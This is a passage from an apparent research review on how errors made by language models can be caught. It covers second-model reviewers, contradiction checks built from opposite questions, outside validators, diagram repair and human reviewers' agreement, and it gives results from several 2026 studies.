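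*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a clearer advantage for adding a different model as a reviewer, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the documents found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well a model finds its own mistakes. Song could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

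Asking models opposite questions can expose some of their shared errors without a correct answer to compare against. If two models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each has made a mistake. In three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, such contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted in their written answers, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

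For Yale, the questions would be whether it is one particular university and whether it is a kind of university. The check catches a model that answers yes to both, since those answers contradict each other, but misses one that answers yes only to the second, which is wrong but consistent. WiCleanData's questions have the same weakness. They also test a different distinction, which of two classes is broader, and never offer instance-of as an answer.

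### Using information from outside the model

A check is more useful if it uses information that the writer didn't rely on. The query about dates of birth does this, because the date can come from a record and the rule doesn't depend on how the model understands "kind of". A JSON validator also provides an outside signal, and GPT-4o corrected its schema echoes after receiving a validator's error messages.

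The feedback a model receives has to suit the type of error it is trying to repair. In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (Liang, Liang and Wang, 2026), three older models repaired class diagrams with help that included outside knowledge and reports from software that detects defects. They repaired every unused class and circular dependency, which software can identify exactly, but only 46 percent of the problems with how classes were connected, where the right answer depends more on the meaning of the description. The study used three diagrams and several repair methods, so it offers only modest support for this explanation.

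A narrower question can help even when the same model answers it. Jin and colleagues had a model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1 percent of the correct ones. A similar question about Yale might be "Can there be several Yales?" instead of "Is Yale a subclass of university?" Nobody appears to have tested whether such questions catch class-instance confusion.

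Human reviewers can also provide an outside check, but their reliability depends on what they have to judge. Two people independently marked errors in 40 of the reasoning traces that Rahmanian and colleagues collected. Their agreement, measured as an F1 score, was 94 percent for mismatches between the reasoning and the diagram, 80 percent for mismatches between the description and the reasoning, and 62 percent for faults within the reasoning itself. Reviewers are therefore likely to do best when they have two things to compare, such as a database entry and the definition of its class.
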